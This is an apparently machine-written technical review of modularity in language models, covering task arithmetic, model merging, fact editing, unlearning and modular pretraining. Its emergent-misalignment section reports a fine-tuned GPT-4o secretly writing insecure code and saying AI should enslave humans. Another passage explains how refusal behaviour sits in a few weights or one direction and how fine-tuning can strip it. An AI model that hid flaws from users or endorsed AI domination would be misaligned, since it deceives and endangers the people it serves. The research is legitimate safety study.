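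Curvature may not be essential to the result. The researchers also split the weights using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method that needs no data, and removed the weakest parts. In the same model, this left 3.0% of training passages and 17.5% of quotations, and damaged general prediction slightly less than the curvature edit did. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on quotations in a smaller model, and in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. In the classifier, it cut the share of memorised wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the classifier then gave the true label for 66.5% of those pictures.

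Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories permanently, since further training may bring them back. When they varied how much of a memorised passage the prompt contained, the edited language model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens, up from 6.6.

### Cost, scale and "true" mechanisms

Full decomposition takes a lot of computation even for a small model. VPD needs a separate network to predict which subcomponents matter. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model they analysed. Targeted decomposition takes much less computation. Isolating CSS took about 7% as much as the full decomposition, but the largest model that Vigouroux and Sharkey tested has only 85 million parameters outside its embeddings.

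Comparing VPD runs with different random seeds, as researchers did for SAEs, gives no clear sign of one true set of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each VPD subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the V vectors and 0.48 for the U vectors, compared with 0.13 before training. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 despite splitting features much more, so repeatability is a poor guide to whether a method has found the model's own mechanisms.

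Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. To edit a model, it may be enough that the pieces in any one decomposition behave as predicted. VPD's weakness under adversarial ablation is a more direct concern. They argue that a researcher who deletes the subcomponents for biology is unlikely to hit a ruinous combination by accident, unless the decomposition has systematic flaws. They don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

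## Can fine-tuning add or remove one capability without touching the rest?

Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, can often add a capability with little damage to others, but training on narrow examples sometimes changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Removing a capability is harder. Current methods can lower a model's score on tests of dangerous knowledge close to chance, but they also damage related harmless knowledge, and further training can restore much of the knowledge that seemed to be gone.

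### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Hand edits of parameter components require researchers to know what a piece of the network does. Fine-tuning doesn't, and Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that one can add and subtract its results. They defined a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original.

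Take a model with only three weights, and fine-tune one copy on code and another on legal text.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on code | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuned on law | 2.0 | −1.3 | 0.3 |
| Task vector for code | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Task vector for law | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Original plus both vectors | 2.4 | −1.3 | 0.5 |
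| Original minus the code vector | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0.3 |

Adding both vectors gives the model the code version's first weight and the legal version's second. The changes to the third weight cancel, so the combined model lacks a change that each specialist had. Subtracting the code vector should make the model worse at code, but it also moves the third weight to the value that legal training gave it. In practice, researchers multiply the vectors by a factor they choose using separate test data.

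To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the loss on ordinary text rose by only about 0.03 nats. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. Training the model directly to get worse at predicting toxic text removed all toxic output but destroyed its ability to write anything else. The toxicity figures measure how often the model writes toxic text, so they don't show whether it lost the ability to write it.

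The team tested addition on CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. A model with two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and one with all eight kept 91.2%. Vectors can also form analogies. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp reviews, the team calculated

τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text).

With a mid-sized language model, this gave 93.0% accuracy, compared with 92.3% from training on labelled Amazon reviews alone and 93.4% from training on labelled Yelp reviews. The skill of judging sentiment therefore seems at least partly separable from the kind of text it was learned on.

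### When is addition clean?

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave an exact condition, which they call weight disentanglement. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ for input x, and let θ₀ be the original weights. For two tasks with different inputs, f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) must equal

- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) if x belongs to task 1
- f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) if x belongs to task 2
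- f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to neither.

Each vector must therefore change the output only on its own task. To measure how far a model departs from this condition, the team counted how often adding the other task's vector changed a prediction. In CLIP, predictions rarely changed when the multipliers α were small and changed more often when they exceeded 1.

Task vectors can interfere even when they change different weights. Suppose a network's output is w₁w₂, both weights start at 1, and each of two task vectors raises a different weight by 0.5. Either vector alone raises the output by 0.5, but together they raise it by 1.25 rather than 1, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. These vectors are perpendicular, so being perpendicular is not enough to prevent interference. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a critical assumption behind adding task vectors.

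Linearised fine-tuning avoids this interaction. It replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the original weights:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀).

Here ∇f lists how much a tiny change in each weight would change the output. In the example, both entries are 1, so the two vectors together raise the output by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the sum of their separate effects. But task 2's vector can still affect task 1 directly. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this effect disappears only if τ₂ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x of task 1. The condition holds if the tasks rely on separate features, but generally fails if they share any.

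Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on eight image tasks. For subtraction, they chose the multiplier so that the model kept about 95% of its accuracy on a control task. All figures are average accuracy in percent.

| CLIP model | Edit | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linearised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Add all eight vectors (higher is better) | 48.4 | 71.4 | 76.5 |
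| Small | Subtract the task's vector (lower is better) | 48.4 | 24.0 | 10.9 |
| Large | Add all eight vectors (higher is better) | 64.4 | 85.1 | 88.5 |
| Large | Subtract the task's vector (lower is better) | 64.4 | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Pretraining seems to produce much of this separability. When the small model started from random weights, it reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks after fine-tuning, but adding the eight vectors gave only 5.5%, about the same as guessing. This may be partly because a network that starts from random weights has to change much more to learn a task, and larger changes make the vectors interfere more.

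Liu and colleagues propose a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the columns of each weight update perpendicular, and report that it improves several ways of combining task vectors. They also treat the nearly perpendicular weight columns in CLIP as a clue that different tasks use different features. This is weak evidence, because even random directions in 768 dimensions are typically within about two degrees of perpendicular. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes another penalty, which needs no data from the other tasks.

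### Merging language models

Developers often merge specialised language models by averaging their task vectors and adding some multiple of the average to the original model. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such merges in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. Fifteen did about as well as the original model or better, and seven did far worse, with none in between. One of the failures combined a mathematics specialist and a code specialist, both based on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives scores in percent.

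| Test | Mathematics specialist | Code specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.4 | 81.8 | 22.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 34.1 | 59.8 | 13.4 |
| Average of six tests, including GSM8K | 61.5 | 64.8 | 49.5 |

The original model averaged 68.0 on the six tests, so the merged model was worse than having no specialist training at all.

Lee and colleagues measure interference at each weight by the variance of the K specialists' changes:

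I = (τ₁² + … + τ_K²)/K − (average τ)².

In the three-weight example, the changes to the third weight were 0.2 and −0.2, which gives a variance of 0.04. The changes to the first weight were 0.4 and 0, which also gives 0.04. The measure therefore counts both direct conflict and changes that only one specialist made. The team's warning score is c√(I/K), where I is now averaged over the MLP weights and c is the multiplier on the average task vector. The score flagged five of the seven failures and none of the harmless merges. The team predicted 14 outcomes in advance and got 12 right.

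The score may only detect models that have moved too far from the original, because the total size of the changes separated failures from successes about as well. The evidence is also narrow. Four of the five flagged merges included a code specialist from the Qwen2.5 family, and the team built the fifth pair itself. The other 28 public pairs it screened included no code specialists, and all scored below half the threshold. One failed merge that was not flagged combined a code model with its own instruction-tuned version. Its performance fell from 68.1 to 39.3, so merging can fail even when both models specialise in the same thing.

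Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* that the success of a merge depended much more on the choice of tasks than on the merging method. They took 25 random groups of eight models, each fine-tuned from Mistral-7B for a different task, and merged each group into one model. In about two thirds of the groups, the merged model lost more than 30% of the specialist's score on at least one task. In only one group were the losses within 10% on every task. Failures were more common when the specialists had very different activations, but conflicts between their weights were a poor predictor of failure.

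That seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, whose score is based on weights, but Cao and colleagues used relative measures of conflict. One was the share of weights that two specialists changed in opposite directions, which ignores how far the weights moved. Lee and colleagues also found that changes in opposite directions didn't help predict failure.

These findings count against TIES, a popular method that tries to reduce interference by resolving such conflicts. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, chooses a sign for each weight's change by vote, and discards changes with the opposite sign. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested six merging methods on four models, with 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. Models merged with TIES scored about the same as the original models. Only plain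 task arithmetic consistently beat both the original and the individual fine-tuned versions, usually by less than 1%.

Lee and colleagues' method, PRISM, reduces each averaged change by an amount that depends on the interference in its layer. It raised the failed merge's average across six tests to 67.8, but its update was only 2.2% as large as the plain average. Shrinking all the changes equally to reach the same total size worked just as well, scoring 68.1. Both methods avoid collapse mainly by staying close to the original model. On harder mathematics problems, the PRISM model scored 30.2%, compared with the specialist's 53.6%, so it lost much of the added skill. It scored slightly higher than the original model on programming.

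### How much does fine-tuning have to change?

Fine-tuning usually changes nearly all of a model's weights, but only a few of the changes may matter. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested this by grafting. They took the original model and gave a small set of weights their fine-tuned values:

θ_grafted = γθ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ)θ_original,

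where γ is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for all others. An optimiser chose the set that worked best. In RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, fewer than 8,500 weights (0.01% of the total) typically preserved at least 95% of the fine-tuned score. On judging film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4%, the same as the fully fine-tuned one within the margin of error.

The 8,500 weights don't contain the whole skill, because the model still needs the other 99.99%, which keep their original values. When the researchers set weights to zero instead of keeping their original values, the model failed even with 90% of the weights left in place. Fine-tuning on these tasks probably makes small adjustments to abilities the model already has.

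The small sets of parameters separated tasks fairly well. In a model trained on eight tasks together, the sets for different tasks barely overlapped, and grafting one set mainly helped its own task and similar ones. Combining the sets for several tasks kept about 70% of the gains on those tasks.

Grafting also reduced forgetting. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained a model on three tasks in turn, its score on the first fell from 88.0% to 67.5%. With a separate set of weights for each task, it fell only to 86.5%. But they had to restore the matching set before each test, so the method works only if the task is known in advance.

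Results depend heavily on how the model was trained. With AdamW, a widely used optimiser, no small set worked for models fine-tuned on a single task unless training also penalised changes to the weights. Later work suggests that it is also difficult to choose the important parts before fine-tuning. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that the circuits for a task move during fine-tuning, so circuits identified beforehand become outdated. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) therefore estimates which parts will matter after training. Training those parts worked better than training the ones that mattered at the start, and choosing larger components worked better than choosing individual neurons.

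### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps in changing it, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. The researchers located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability returned.

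Next, they edited the weights of a single MLP layer to make the model give a false answer. Edits at the layers where tracing found a fact were no more successful than edits elsewhere. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The average edit achieved over 96% of the possible change at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, the researchers found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and measures of success. In one version of the task, designed to resemble tracing, the tracing results did help explain edit success, but the choice of layer still mattered more.

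An edit to a transformer can change its answer even though the old fact may still be in its weights. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override information that another layer supplies.

*LACUNA* (2026) cites later evidence that targeting the weights selected by such methods doesn't explain the success of unlearning either. It adds that researchers normally can't independently check where knowledge is stored, and comparing localisation methods shows only whether they agree. LACUNA is a testbed that avoids this problem by fixing which weights will store some information before the model is trained on it.

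### When narrow training spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

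When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model stayed aligned on other questions, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause misalignment. Without that reason for the request, the training seems to have taught GPT-4o something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people flawed code.

Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a possible mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after this kind of training. One latent, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, had an especially strong effect. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model less so. The latent is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. If a model uses one direction for bad character in many contexts, strengthening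 that direction may be an easier way to predict insecure code than learning a habit specific to code.

Two studies from 2026 partly support this explanation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty, with a direction taken from the original model, lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The steering also made the model more honest than the original on a separate test, so the direction for honesty had survived the fine-tuning. But about half of the misaligned answers remained, so dishonesty can't be the whole problem.

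*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how fine-tuning changed a model's activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The changes overlapped moderately or strongly, as one would expect if both used the same directions in activation space. The researchers also tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong example. Activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later get misaligned answers, so the spread of misalignment depends on the original model as well as the training data.

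### When alignment training doesn't spread

Good behaviour often doesn't spread in the same way, though developers would like it to. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models directly on cases similar to a test of misbehaviour. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not.

Other training generalized much better. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants the model to act and why. But Jack Lindsey (December 2026) writes in "Interpretability team priorities update" that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that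 efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These results fit Betley and colleagues' security-class control. In both cases, the spread seems to depend less on the subject of the examples than on what they imply about the assistant's reasons. A model can learn to pass one kind of test without changing its general character, while advice and explanations may affect features that it uses in many situations. But no experiment has yet compared good and bad behaviour under matched conditions. There may also be less room for alignment scores to rise than to fall, since the original Llama model in the financial-advice experiment already averaged 98.7.

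### Removing knowledge

Most unlearning methods for finished models train on two sets of text: a forget set with the unwanted knowledge and a retain set with knowledge that the model should keep. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), in 2024. As *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it pushes a layer's activations on the forget set towards a fixed noise vector, while keeping its activations on the retain set close to those of the original model. The training minimises

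‖h(t) − cu‖², averaged over tokens t in the forget set, plus
α‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖², averaged over tokens t in the retain set.

Here h(t) is the layer's activation vector in the model being trained, and h₀(t) is the corresponding vector in the original model. The vector u is a random direction, c sets the size of the noise, and α sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge. On dangerous subjects, later layers then receive noise that they can't use to produce the answer.

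In a 7-billion-parameter model, the unlearning method RMU lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from about 64% to 31%, when guessing would give 25%. The average score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one point, but scores fell more in the test's neighbouring subjects, including on ordinary questions about virology and computer security.

RMU damages related knowledge because related texts produce similar activations. Suppose it changes a single weight matrix so that the matrix's output on a dangerous text moves by v. If x is the matrix's input for that text, scaled to length 1, the smallest such change is vxᵀ. This change also moves the output on a harmless text, with input y of the same length, by v(x · y). The harmless text's output therefore moves 10% as far if the cosine similarity between x and y is 0.1, and 90% as far if it is 0.9.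 RMU can protect the more similar text by using only the part of x perpendicular to y, but this requires a weight change about 2.3 times as large and happens only if the retain set contains text like y.

The forget set also contains harmless words. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) points out that most methods weight every token in a passage equally, including punctuation and words unrelated to the unwanted knowledge. It proposes training only on the tokens whose predictions depend most on that knowledge.

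Another way to reduce the damage is to start with a less entangled model, as Wybitul and colleagues did in the experiment described in the first section, but this requires planning during pretraining.

### Does the knowledge come back?

A model can score low after unlearning and still have the knowledge in its weights. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in 2024 by retraining unlearned models on some of the removed facts and asking about others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of retraining. Since they could not have learned those facts from the retraining data, most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

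A more recent test gave a different result. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied several unlearning methods to the same kind of model that RMU's inventors had used, then trained it further on texts from the hazardous subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent after 125 training steps. GSU is the team's own method. NPO, another standard method, trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely.

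| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 65.4 | 43.8 |
| NPO | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| RMU | 34.8 | 32.5 |
| GSU | 34.1 | 30.2 |

Little knowledge returned with any of the methods. But the further training was fairly light, and different texts or longer training might restore more. Deeb and Roger's result shows that a model can pass one test of this kind and fail another.

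The same team also studied whether unlearning can stop a model from learning something new. They further trained the models on biographies of invented authors, which the models had never seen. A measure of how much of the text could be extracted rose from 0.03 to 0.26 for a model treated with RMU, and from 0.11 to 0.33 for one treated with NPO. These increases come from new learning, so they aren't evidence of whether old knowledge returns. But they show that a method can suppress a model's answers without making the subject much harder to learn.

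GSU (gradient-sealed unlearning) is meant to make that learning harder. It briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find which neurons become more active. It then trains the original model to push the inputs of those neurons' gates far below zero. The gates use the SiLU function described earlier. Its slope is 0.5 at zero but only about −0.0004 at −10, so very little gradient reaches the weights that feed the gates.

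GSU only partly sealed the chosen gates. In one model, it reduced their average slope by about 24% on the forbidden subject and by 11% on text the model was supposed to keep. Protection varied widely between models. Among retrained models that remained useful for other tasks, the highest extraction score for a small Llama model fell from 50.1% without protection to 27.9% with GSU. For the largest model in the study, with 9 billion parameters, the score was over 98% with or without GSU.

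### Does safety behaviour have weights of its own?

The tendency to refuse harmful requests seems easier to separate from a model's other abilities than dangerous knowledge is. Boyi Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 3% of the weights in the chat models they studied were important for safety but not for general usefulness. Removing those weights made the models much less safe but did little harm to their other abilities. That year, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a single direction in the activations.

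This kind of modularity makes safety training fragile, because someone can remove it without making the model less capable. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights needed for safe behaviour, further fine-tuning could still undo the safety training by changing other weights.

Lee and colleagues warn that ordinary editing could also weaken safety by accident, because discarding small changes during a merge could remove fragile safety training. Their tests measured only capabilities, so a merged model that shows no loss on them would still need separate safety tests.

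## Can a network be trained to be modular from the start?

Developers can train a network so that most of what it learns about a chosen subject ends up in a part they can remove. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing that part had almost the same effect as leaving the subject out of the training data. Other designs separate experts or connections without assigning them to chosen subjects, but it is less clear that a subject can be removed cleanly from these networks. All of these methods have trouble with knowledge that several subjects share.

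### Leaving the subject out

The most direct way to keep a capability out of a network is to remove the relevant texts before training. Researchers judge other methods against this one, called data filtering, because a filtered model has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to bring back.

With filtering, a developer who wants to offer one version of a model with virology and another without it must train two models. Filters can also misclassify texts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of hazardous texts. It removes over 8% of the training data, but only 44% of the texts it removes are hazardous.

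### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Gradient routing keeps the data but controls which weights learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the network process every text normally and change only the calculation of the gradients. If a is a neuron's activation, they replace ∂L/∂a with

m · ∂L/∂a,

where m depends on the text. With m = 1, the neuron learns as usual. With m = 0, the weights that feed the neuron learn nothing through it from this text.

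In a first test, they trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the pictures. Pictures of 0 to 4 trained only the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 trained only the other 16. They also penalised the total activation. A new decoder that received only the second 16 numbers could rebuild the digits 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same output for every digit from 0 to 4. Leaving out data would not have achieved this, because when the team trained a network on only one set of digits, its 32 numbers still held enough information to rebuild the other set.

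The method separated knowledge less cleanly in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. The team chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and restricted training on them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Removing those neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (1.94 nats) than on hazardous biology texts (1.69 nats), so the rest of the model had come to depend on them too. The team then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and tried to restore its biology knowledge with two example texts. The loss on biology stayed 0.18 nats above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text, so the model had lost some of its biology knowledge.

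Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), trains the network to work without the removable part. It sorts the training data into three groups:

| Training text | Weights in use | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | All | Removable weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the removable weights | Permanent weights only |

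The last row prevents much of the damage that Cloud and colleagues had to repair, because the permanent weights regularly have to manage alone.

SGTM also applies the mask to weights rather than activations. Blocking the gradient at a neuron cuts off the learning signal to everything before it, which disrupts training, and the neuron's outgoing weights can still learn from the forbidden text. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the gradients normally and then discard those for the permanent weights.

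### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the main test of SGTM, researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier labelled 3.7% of the tokens as biology. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, and set them to zero after training.

They compared the result with two filtered models. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Each figure in the table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A higher figure is better for biology and worse for the other subjects.

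| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general subjects because the training time saved by filtering went to those subjects. SGTM required 5% or 6% more computation (the paper gives both figures). It removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, probably because many articles without the biology label also contain some biology.

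Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model did. This took 92 million biology tokens for SGTM and the strict filter, and 85 million for the weak filter. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, needed only 13 million. SGTM's loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, even when both models started with equal general ability. Some of the biology was therefore easy to recover, although most was not.

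The strict separation also makes the full model worse at biology. Before removal, an ordinary model could have matched SGTM's loss on biology with 85% less computation. Biology articles could train only the small reserved part, so it had to learn almost everything specific to biology. A looser version had a larger reserved part and let biology articles also train the embeddings and some output weights. This reduced the 85% figure to 30%, but the same figure after removal also fell, from 99% to 88%, so removal left the model better at biology than the strict version did. A developer who wants to give trusted users a good biology model and everyone else a model without biology therefore has to compromise on at least one.

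### How unlabelled text finds the right place

Gradient routing tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. The removable part learns from labelled text and then also helps to predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the permanent weights to correct. Absorption means something different for sparse autoencoders, where a specific latent activates in place of a general one.

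Suppose the right output is 1 and the network adds a contribution r from the removable part to a contribution p from the permanent part, with a loss of

(1 − r − p)².

Labelled text has raised r to 0.9, while p is still 0. If unlabelled text now trains both at the same rate, they rise until r = 0.95 and p = 0.05. Removing r then leaves only 0.05. Data filtering removes the labelled text, and the unlabelled text trains an ordinary network, which can learn the whole output.

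This works only if the removable part is active when the network processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of text its own expert and uses only one expert at a time. DEMix sent unlabelled examples of the unwanted stories to the expert for ordinary stories, which learned from them, so removing the other expert achieved nothing unless every story had the right label.

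Absorption can also draw in neighbouring subjects. When Cloud and colleagues restricted training on the token "California" to one position in the residual stream of several layers, the tokens most closely aligned with that position later included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This helps if the labels miss part of a dangerous subject, but it is a problem if the neighbouring subjects are worth keeping.

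Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then measured how much Spanish was learned outside the removable part. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for data filtering.

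Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which may be a good sign for larger models. But the range is short, and even the largest model tested is tiny by current standards. Languages are the easiest capabilities to separate, as earlier sections described, so leakage could be much higher for hazardous biology, which shares most of its vocabulary with harmless biology.

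### A test with several subjects and larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects and to models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, gives each layer a large core MLP and a small extra MLP for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …,

where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and each m is 1 if the developer switches that subject on and 0 otherwise. Four subjects allow 16 combinations from one training run.

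A restricted text always trains its own module, but it trains the shared weights only with a probability that the developer sets. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject, because the whole network can learn from the text, but it also makes removal less complete.

The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM did about as well as five separately filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on the ones it removed, using a fifth of the training computation. Removal also withstood fine-tuning on about half a million tokens much better than an unlearning method applied after training, though this was a lighter test than the one used for SGTM on Wikipedia.

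A simpler design did equally well when every text had a label. Researchers train a core model on data without the restricted subjects, freeze it, and then train a small LoRA adapter for each subject. The order of training keeps these subjects separate from the core model, so researchers don't need to control gradients during pretraining.

GRAM did better than LoRA in more difficult conditions. With all four modules switched on, GRAM kept its performance on each subject, whereas the LoRA additions interfered with one another. The experiment was also repeated with labels on only half of the data. Each model's score was the fraction of the ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a lower score on a removed subject is better. GRAM scored 0.60, while data filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85.

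In the tests of model size, removal became more complete as the models grew, for both GRAM and filtering. Roland and colleagues think that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning ordinary language, which they can also get from general text. Larger models learn more that is specific to the subject, so they lose more when it is missing. However, the team trained each model only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's score on virology at the largest size was unexpectedly high. The tests measured loss, and none included the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, which could weaken the separation.

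### Why ordinary experts don't specialise by subject

Each token in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a few experts, but this doesn't make the model modular by subject. The experts in ordinary MoE models tend to specialise in kinds of token, such as prepositions or names. A single document therefore uses most of them, and there may be no separate set of medical experts to remove.

One likely reason is load balancing. Developers add a penalty that stops the router from sending everything to a few experts:

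n · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ).

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. Suppose there are four experts, each token uses one, and the training batch is a single medical article. If one expert handles the whole article, the penalty is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. If the four experts share it equally, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. Training therefore spreads the article's tokens across the experts. Sorting tokens by type is an easy way to keep the penalty low, because nearly every article contains prepositions, names and verbs.

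Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, made all the tokens of a document choose from a shared pool of experts. The router first averages its preferences over the document and keeps the experts with the highest averages. In this example, it keeps two of four:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Second token | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
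| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The pool contains experts 2 and 3, so the first token, which would normally go to expert 1, goes to expert 3. Different documents can have different pools, and no one has to label their subjects. The team also balanced the load over many documents at once, so that the penalty spreads documents across experts without splitting up individual documents.

EMO has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. It has 128 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. The team trained it and an ordinary MoE model of the same design on the same trillion tokens. The table shows percentage scores with all experts available.

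| Test | Ordinary MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two models as equal, but EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five lines.

EMO did much better than the ordinary model when most of their experts were deleted. For each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the researchers used a small set of examples to find the experts that the router preferred, and deleted the rest. With 32 of the 128 experts left in each layer, EMO lost about 1 point and the ordinary model about 10. With 16 left, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts they used, EMO's groups corresponded to topics such as health or US politics,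 while the ordinary model's corresponded to parts of speech and similar patterns.

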